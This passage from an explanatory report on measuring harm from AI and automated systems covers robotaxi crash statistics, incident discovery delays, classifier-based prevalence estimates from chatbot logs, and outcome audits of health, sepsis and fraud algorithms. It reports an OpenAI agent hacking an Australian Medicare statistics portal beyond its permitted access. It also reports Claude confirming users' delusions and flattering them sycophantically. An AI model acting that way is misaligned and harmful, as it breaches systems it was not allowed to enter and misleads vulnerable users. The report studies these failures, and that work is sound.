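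The average also combines cities with very different results. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the cars crashed slightly more often than people did, though the sample there was small. Waymo did not drive on freeways without a human during the study period, and 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) similarly object to the company's own figures because its cars use only city roads it has mapped in advance. These are good reasons not to extend the results to other roads or other companies' cars, but they do not undermine the finding for the streets where Waymo operates.

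The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or half asleep, which is one reason the president of IIHS gave for the cars' better record. That average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, since drunk drivers are part of the traffic that robotaxis would replace. A sober, careful person deciding whether to ride in one needs a stricter baseline, and their own risk may fall by much less than 68%.

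Even this measurement depends on Waymo's willingness to share its mileage and on researchers reading crash descriptions by hand. IIHS researchers warn that manual reading cannot keep up as fleets grow, and the institute wants a national system that records crashes and miles in a standard form.

### How much a clean record proves

Deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive a very long way before its record is much use for estimating their rate. If the true risk of a death is p per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so if the risk were above 3/n, a record with no deaths would have had less than about a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if no events occur in n trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk per trial is about 3/n.

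In recent years about 1.2 people have died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that it is below this rate, a fleet needs

3 / (1.2 per 100 million miles) = 250 million miles

without a single death. If one person dies, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the fleet needs 395 million miles. With two deaths it needs 525 million. Waymo's 271 million miles would therefore be just enough if nobody had died in any crash involving its driverless cars, and too few if one person had. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is only a rough baseline for a fleet that drives in cities.

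A fleet twice as safe as human drivers could easily fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. The miles also have to come from cars that are alike in the ways that affect safety. A company that replaces its driving software can argue that the old record still applies, but that argument depends on the company's own judgement that the update added no new danger. Serious injuries are common enough to give an earlier answer, provided that whatever prevents them also prevents deaths.

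The rule applies to other systems too. If a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 people and none of them becomes psychotic, the true risk could still be as high as 0.3%, which would be 3 million people among a billion users. The 0.3% limit holds only if the developer checked on all 1,000 people, including any who stopped replying.

### Breaches that came to light months later

When neither the operator nor the victim is likely to notice an event, a lack of reports is even weaker evidence that no harm occurred. This is a particular problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers and the internet with little supervision.

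Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a case from emails and text messages that the Australian government released. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI was running an agent internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent was researching medical spending, and it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

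OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

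OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, so the breach may have done little direct harm. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the breach happened during internal training and evaluation, not in a product that customers were using. But the delay would have been the same if the agent had taken more sensitive data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The word "known" matters because a count of such cases in August would have found none.

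The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. A deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when the company's logs recorded the breach but no one had read them.

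Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that an OpenAI security test in the summer of 2026 compromised another AI company's systems, and that developers then quickly identified similar, previously undiscovered incidents at other firms. The number of known incidents rose because people had started looking, so the increase does not show whether agents had become more dangerous.

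Automatic alarms help, but they miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also point out that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but no widely used system does this for AI. Such a system would be meant to record events like the Medicare breach, which exposed a weakness before anyone had lost much.

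Late discovery also distorts trends. In the AIID's driverless-car data, incidents entered the record an average of 170 days after the event. Abraham and colleagues correct for this by using past delays to estimate how many recent incidents have not yet been recorded. The correction cannot account for incidents that nobody ever finds. Those may be most common with open-weight models, because Matias and Zhang note that the developers of these models have difficulty observing incidents. A search like OpenAI's would be possible only if the people running the models had kept logs and wanted to search them.

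## Classifiers run over real conversations

A company that stores its users' conversations can search them for signs of harm, including harm that nobody has reported. People can't read millions of chats a day, so companies use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. These are now usually language models following written instructions.

### From a definition to a percentage

Building a classifier begins with defining what it should detect. The same sentence can appear in a novelist's draft, a joke about a bad day at work and a real plan for suicide, so the classifier's instructions have to explain how to tell them apart. OpenAI writes guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of a particular kind of distress and what good and bad replies look like. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists,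 psychologists and primary care practitioners supported this research, for example by writing ideal replies or rating different models' replies.

A model then labels a sample of conversations. Anthropic does this with a tool, once called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, that lets its researchers study chats without reading them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that Claude, the company's chatbot, answers a fixed list of questions about each conversation, such as whether the assistant ever pushed back on the user. The tool tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups the open-ended ones by similarity, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The tool drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and researchers see only the descriptions and counts.

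Next, people label some of the same conversations to estimate how often the classifier is wrong. This raises privacy concerns because someone has to read real chats. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) checked a small subset of labels by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. Finally, the company divides the number of flagged conversations by the sample size and adjusts the result for the classifier's estimated error rate.

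If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where the assistant behaved well. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option and not to draw conclusions about harm from questions that lack one. It also warns that the descriptions of groups sometimes make the conversations in them sound worse than they were.

### One week of distress on ChatGPT

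In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of distress and for how much a recent update to GPT-5 had improved ChatGPT's replies.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired replies, real traffic | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
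| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, but the share of messages also counts implicit ones. Some users show more than one kind of distress, so the rows overlap. The first row corresponds to the 560,000 people mentioned earlier, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put each of the other two groups at 1.2 million.

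Like the 0.07% figure, the 0.15% figure for suicide counts distress regardless of its cause, so it would include people ChatGPT talked out of suicide, people it made worse and people it did not affect. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, and some of them presumably told a chatbot. Attachment is closer to being an effect of the product, since nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it, but it is still unclear whether attached users would otherwise have had more friends or been lonelier.

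A weekly figure also gives only a wide range for the number of people who show signs of psychosis or mania over a year. If the weekly share and the number of users stay the same, the yearly total is between 560,000 (the same people every week) and about 29 million (different people each week).

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new figures within six months to a year, to show whether its changes had made these problems less common. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and mentioned new tests that simulate long conversations, but gave no new prevalence figures. OpenAI had already warned that later measurements might not be comparable with the first, because its taxonomies and methods were still changing.

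The headline improvement of 65% to 80% is a reduction in replies that "do not fully comply with desired behavior" under OpenAI's taxonomies. It is hard to interpret, partly because OpenAI uses those taxonomies both to train the model and to grade it. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated graders scored the new model as 92% compliant, up from 27% for the earlier GPT-5. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations found smaller improvements, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the earlier GPT-5, so the two columns in the table do not measure the same change. Neither column measures what happened to the users who received the replies.

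The clinicians also disagreed with one another fairly often. They reached the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable in 71–77% of cases. How good that is depends on the share of replies they marked as undesirable. If each clinician marked half of the replies as undesirable, chance agreement would be 50%, and 74% agreement would give a Cohen's kappa of 0.48. If each marked only a fifth as undesirable, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.19. These percentages are not a check on the prevalence figures, because the clinicians were judging ChatGPT's replies and not whether its users were ill.

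### Why small errors matter so much

In the earlier example, a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% screened a million users, 700 of whom (0.07%) had signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that a better classifier has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 99.9%. (All the error rates here are illustrative.)

true flags = 700 × 0.9 = 630

false flags = 999,300 × 0.001 ≈ 999

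The classifier flags 1,629 people, or 0.163% of users, and more than 60% of the flags are wrong. Someone who knew the error rates could still recover the true prevalence:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.00163 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) ≈ 0.0007, or 0.07%

The trouble is that the correction requires an extremely accurate figure for specificity. If the real specificity were 99.95%, the classifier would make only about 500 false flags and would flag 0.113% of users. An analyst who still believed it was 99.9% would calculate

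(0.00113 − 0.001) / 0.899 ≈ 0.00014, or 0.014%

This is about a fifth of the true figure, because the analyst's assumed specificity was off by 0.05 percentage points. If the real specificity were 99.85%, the same analyst would get 0.126%, almost twice the true figure.

Distinguishing a specificity of 99.9% from one of 99.95% requires reading a great many conversations. Among 10,000 conversations from people without the condition, a classifier with the lower specificity would make about 10 false flags and one with the higher specificity about five, but either could easily produce either number by chance.

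Checking the flags themselves takes much less work. Reading 400 of the 1,629 would show that about 39% were real cases, to within about five percentage points, and multiplying that share by the number of flags removes most of the false alarms from the count. But this doesn't find the 70 people the classifier missed. They are scattered among 998,000 others, so a reader would have to go through about 14,000 unflagged users to find one. Known cases from a separate source, such as logs donated by people who had delusions, can help estimate how many cases the classifier misses, though it may do better on severe, lengthy cases than on mild ones.

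False alarms can also hide progress. If the real cases in the first example halved and the false flags stayed at 999, correct flags would fall from 630 to 315, but total flags would fall by only 19%.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where it compares the task to testing for a rare disease and explains that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. But its post gives no sensitivity or specificity for the classifiers, so readers cannot correct the 0.07% figure or judge how far off it might be. The figure is good evidence that such conversations are a small share of use but numerous in absolute terms. It is too uncertain to show whether ChatGPT users are more or less prone to psychosis than other people.

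### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

A larger published study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for something subtler than a mental health emergency in about 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude from one week in December 2025. In the study, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values.

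A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. The team therefore measured mainly disempowerment potential, meaning that the conversation was of a kind that could disempower the user. It has three forms:

- Reality distortion potential is severe if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion.
- Value judgement distortion potential is severe if the user systematically hands over moral judgement to Claude.
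- Action distortion potential is severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

A conversation counts as actual disempowerment only if it shows some sign that the user adopted a false belief, or acted or made a judgement at odds with their own values. Some users sent a romantic interest or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The team found the approximate rates below. The figures for mild and moderate potential come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

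| Form | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Because so many Claude conversations are about software, the overall average understates the rate in personal conversations. Potential was also more common among users who seemed vulnerable, dependent on Claude or attached to it. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

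One group description covers conversations in which Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that family members or intelligence services were persecuting the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Another covers conversations in which users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, and Claude supplied it and told them how many hours to wait before sending. Claude seldom invented the false belief itself and more often agreed with one the user had brought, or gave a confident answer about something it could not know, such as what another person was thinking.

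### How far to trust the ratings

The study describes its method more fully than OpenAI's post does, so its weaknesses are easier to see. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, first removed conversations that had little to do with disempowerment, such as purely technical ones, and left 110,233 for Claude Opus 4.5 to rate. In a test on 5,000 conversations, this screening wrongly removed about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for any form of disempowerment potential or any risk factor.

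To check Opus, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on the three forms of potential and four risk factors, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The second figure counts it as a success when Opus rated a moderate conversation severe. Moderate reality distortion potential is about five times as common as severe, so if Opus had rated one in ten of those moderate conversations as severe, the mistakes would make up about half of the severe cases. The team also deliberately included many severe-looking conversations, so the test reveals little about how often Opus flags ordinary ones by mistake. Because there was only one human rater, it is also unknown how often two people would have agreed.

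There is less evidence for the figures on actual distortion. Sharma and colleagues adjusted their instructions until the classifier agreed with them on a handful of real examples. They argue that this gives reasonable assurance against false positives, because a classifier prone to them would have made many obvious mistakes when they searched the data for examples. But about 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and roughly 720 showed signs of actual distortion. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in ten of the 7,200 would produce that number even if none of the cases were real. The researchers consider their rates a likely lower bound, since many people who regret following Claude's advice won't come back to say so. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false positives would inflate the rates. The researchers advise against treating the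 results as precise estimates.

### A rising trend and higher ratings

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary conversations. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

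The new models may have contributed to the increase, but it was spread over several months, which does not fit a sudden change in behaviour at release. Users may also have grown more comfortable discussing personal problems. As models made fewer basic mistakes, people may have sent fewer complaints about failed tasks, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. The researchers could not separate these explanations, but they ruled out a shift towards riskier topics alone, because the rate also rose within those topics.

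In the same data, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three forms. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values and regretted it, but stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. People who don't know their beliefs are false have no reason to complain, so thumbs-up ratings are misleading for this harm.

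This finding supports the worry raised by OpenAI's GPT-4o update. However, it comes from people who chose to rate a conversation, and it does not show how they would have rated a more cautious answer. The researchers also tested a preference model, which does the same job as Meta's reward model. They gave it up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies. Picking the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. Training on this model may therefore be less dangerous than training directly on thumbs-up ratings, but it would not fix the problem.

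Classifiers are more useful for finding a model's faults than for counting the people it has harmed. In its later study of personal guidance, which sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked what they should do. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back as when they didn't. Anthropic used these patterns to write training scenarios, then gave new models the opening of real conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships. Other parts of its training had also changed, so the new scenarios may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a developer can act on a result like this without knowing exactly how many users were worse off, provided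 that the classifier makes similar errors on both models.

### Who writes the definitions

The company whose product might be causing a problem also decides what counts as one. OpenAI began with psychosis and mania because they are serious emergencies, and it covered depression mainly through its work on suicide. That order makes sense for preventing deaths, but it leaves out a slight rise in ordinary unhappiness, which would be the hardest to notice in any other way. Sharma and colleagues do not count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their measure would therefore miss most of the decline in performance that experiments have found after people delegate thinking to a chatbot. Neither choice is dishonest, but each lowers a published number, and a company could make such choices for worse reasons without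 outsiders noticing.

Companies also decide what happens after a flag. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whom it had convinced that the world's fate was in his hands. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Such tools help only if the company runs them and responds to what they flag. The Decoder reports that OpenAI staff debated whether to alert Canadian police about a user's violent ChatGPT logs months before that user became the suspect in a deadly school shooting in February 2026. The company's threshold was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and it contacted the police only after the attack. A lower threshold might have helped, but it would also have sent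 the police to many people who were never going to hurt anyone, as the arithmetic above shows.

Letting outsiders ask the questions is a partial remedy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, proposed in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) that companies share chat logs with researchers, using technical safeguards such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to results to conceal any one person's data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) described a pilot in which groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the researchers could publish unflattering findings. Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the groups of conversations in each study, mostly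 to avoid revealing how users had got around its safeguards.

Outside researchers in the pilot had real independence in choosing their questions, but Anthropic ran the tool and they never saw Claude's conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations, which are less casual. Such mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. None of the three groups set out to measure harm, though the Oxford group studied how people seemed to feel while using Claude.

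There is a good reason for secrecy, since people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and may stop if they think a stranger is reading. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. Anthropic's approach appears to protect users much better. The company gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify anyone from the data it planned to release, and they could not.

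But stronger privacy can make classifiers harder to check. OpenAI plans to encrypt messages so that even the company cannot read them. Fully automated systems would detect safety problems, and human reviewers would be used only for the most serious risks. If OpenAI does this, its classifiers will still produce percentages, but for most conversations nobody will be able to compare the labels with what people wrote. Independent raters could still check the labels for a panel of users who agreed to share their chats, although people with something to hide would be less likely to join.

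### What the logs leave out

Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation on its own, so you can't tell from the rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations how many people are affected. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had 100 of them would have about a 7% chance of at least one with severe potential for reality distortion. If a small number of users account for most of the severe conversations, those users may be in serious trouble, while almost everyone else has a much lower risk. The same conversation can also affect people differently, since asking Claude how to word every text message could be a passing phase for one person but end another person's marriage.

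A conversation log doesn't show what happens after the user leaves. Someone who closes the app after solving their problem looks the same as someone who has just been taken to hospital. Anthropic's tool cannot follow users to find out what happened, because each study draws a separate random sample and the system does not support research on the same users over time. This limit helps protect privacy, since a record of one person's conversations over many months would be much easier to trace back to them.

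The logs also don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. In the study of personal guidance, 22% of people mentioned another source of support, such as a friend or a professional. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead.

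## Audits that compare decisions with outcomes

Organisations that use software to score people often keep records of what happened to those people afterwards, whereas a chatbot's logs stop when the user leaves. Hospitals score patients by how ill they may become, lenders score applicants, and benefit agencies score claims for signs of fraud. These systems can harm people through missed treatment or false accusations, and the people harmed may never learn that software was involved. Hospitals don't tell patients when a program leaves them off a list for extra care, so those patients have no reason to complain.

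An outcome audit can find such harm even when nobody has complained. The auditor matches each person's score at the time of the decision with a record of what happened later, then compares the errors across groups. Outsiders can rarely do this without the organisation's permission or a legal right to the data. The outcome record should be independent of the system and of the people who act on its scores. Otherwise, the audit may partly compare the system with itself.

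### A health score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type scored about 200 million people a year. At the hospital studied, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the help, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

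The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They joined these to medical records, which showed how ill each patient was, and to insurance claims, which showed what each patient's care had cost. Then they checked whether this held at each score:

average illness of Black patients with that score = average illness of White patients with that score

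Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, so the gap did not come only from the way doctors recorded diagnoses.

The program did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and was about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care, distrust and discrimination could explain the difference. Cost was a proxy for need, much as engagement is for welfare, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were even though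 it predicted their costs accurately.

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three programs on the same kind of data, again leaving out race. The table describes the 3% of patients each program scored highest.

| What the program predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
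| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The study's best-known figure, a larger increase from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The simulation used data on how ill patients turned out to be, which no program has in advance, so the table is probably a better guide to what a new prediction target could achieve.

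Neither figure is a count of people harmed. The hospital assumed that the sickest patients would gain most from the extra help, and the audit did not measure what happened to those who missed out. If places are limited, switching to a better target also means that some patients who would have had a place no longer get one.

Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

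The hospital and the manufacturer both held all the data the audit needed. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer with their results, it repeated the analysis on its own records of 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer could have found the problem years earlier by comparing its scores with patients' illnesses, but its industry judged such programs by how well they predicted cost, which did not reveal the problem.

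### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Epic Systems sells electronic medical record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, so staff can start treatment early. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model against 38,455 stays at the university's hospital and published the results in 2021.

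The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss would score 50%. Epic had reported 76–83%, but the researchers found 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, yet it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Clinicians had already spotted many of those, and the model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

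Epic's figure was higher mostly because Epic used a different outcome record. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test if its inputs reflect that staff are already worried about the patient.

A later study of 77,000 patients at the same hospital found that the model was much less accurate early on, when its warnings would have been more useful. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model's accuracy was 87% when the researchers counted its predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

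According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic replied that the 2021 study had set a low threshold for alerts. A low threshold produces more false alarms, but it should also catch more cases, and the model still missed two thirds of them. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold.

The evidence on patient outcomes is harder to dismiss. A study of 11,500 patients had linked the system to a 4% fall in deaths among those with sepsis. A bad alarm harms patients only if they do worse than they would have without it, perhaps because nurses learn to ignore alerts or take silence as reassurance. The two Michigan studies are strong evidence that the model did not work as advertised, but not that it hurt anyone, because neither measured whether patients did worse with it.

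In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) audited the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, with the old version running silently for comparison.

| | Old version | New version |
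|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest and highest site | 65%, 84% | 82%, 92% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, lowest and highest site | 7%, 14% | 13%, 26% |

The second row uses thresholds that catch 60% of cases. The new version was better at every site, and this time the results were in line with Epic's own. Its AUC was still 80–90% when the researchers used only scores from before clinicians had shown any suspicion of sepsis. They also found no age, sex, racial or ethnic group for which it did disproportionately badly.

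Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many patients. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

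Any hospital using the original model could have found its weaknesses, because the scores and the patients' records were in the same computer system. For the 2024 study, the researchers only had to extract them. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without checking them locally. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan audit, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original model, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

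### False accusations in Michigan

When a system is used to accuse people, they can appeal, and their appeals become a record of its mistakes. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, to detect fraudulent benefit claims. MiDAS followed logic trees, according to the federal court opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), so it was simpler than most of what people now call AI. But it made decisions about tens of thousands of people, most without any human review.

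Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) describes how MiDAS charged claimants with fraud. The system searched the records of employers and claimants and flagged possible fraud. It sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox that the claimant might have had no reason to check, and allowed 10 days for a reply. It then notified the claimant of the charge by letter. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount.

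Many of the accusations relied on a faulty calculation, in which the agency averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter to work out whether they had been employed while claiming benefits. Suppose a woman earns $650 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Her $3,900 averages $300 a week over 13 weeks, so she appears to have earned wages in the weeks when she reported none. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives this practice as the reason for 72% of the findings the agency had reversed that year.

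A partial review in 2016 produced the well-known finding that the system had been wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The final figures were somewhat lower. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. It also reversed 44% of 22,589 findings that the computer had started and an investigator had then handled, bringing the total to about 44,000 reversals. An error rate of 44% is still very high. Involving a person may have reduced errors, although the two sets of cases could have differed in other ways.

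The 85% is the share of fraud accusations that the agency could not support, and a few of those people may have cheated. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were reluctant to do. The share of unsupported accusations is still close to what matters for someone facing a fourfold penalty. It does not measure how much fraud MiDAS missed, because the agency reviewed only the people it had accused.

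The agency had warning signs long before the review. On 29 April 2014, a judge threw out a fraud finding against a landscaping worker and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. The worker had correctly reported that he had quit his job, but the system had apparently not used his report. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes several similar rulings from that year. A state audit later found that judges had fully upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016).

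Only about 7% of the fraud findings from this period went through appeals, and people with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so appeals alone couldn't show how many of the other findings were wrong. But the agency held the files and could have checked 100 randomly chosen findings that nobody had appealed. With a true error rate of 85%, a sample of that size would have clearly shown that most were wrong.

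Instead, MiDAS went on making fraud findings without human review until August 2015, more than 15 months after the judge's ruling. The agency finished its own review two years later and began repaying $20.8 million. In February 2019 the state was still trying to find roughly 500 people it owed refunds (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). A court gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). It covered about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), some of whom had waited ten years.

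### Outcomes that nobody observes

Michigan could reopen its accusations because they concerned things that had already happened. A lender has more trouble checking whether it wrongly refused people, because nobody finds out whether an applicant who never got the loan would have repaid it. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because earlier decisions determine whose outcomes (the "labels") get recorded.

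Suppose a lender's program scores 500 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 200 |
| Approved, then defaulted | 20 (5%) | 10 (5%) |
| Refused | 100 | 300 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 0 to 100 | 0 to 300 |

An audit of the loans would find the same default rate in both groups and no sign of a problem. But the 300 people the program refused in group B might all have repaid, or they might all have defaulted. The lender learns of its mistake when a borrower defaults and it loses money, but it never learns that it harmed an applicant by refusing a loan they would have repaid.

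The usual way to fill the gap is to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved applicants with the same income, debts and so on. This method fails if the decisions depended on something outside the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that judges who decide on pretrial release, and applicants who turn down a loan offer, may know more than the recorded facts. The method also fails if the lender refuses everyone of a certain kind, because there are then no similar approved applicants to compare them with.

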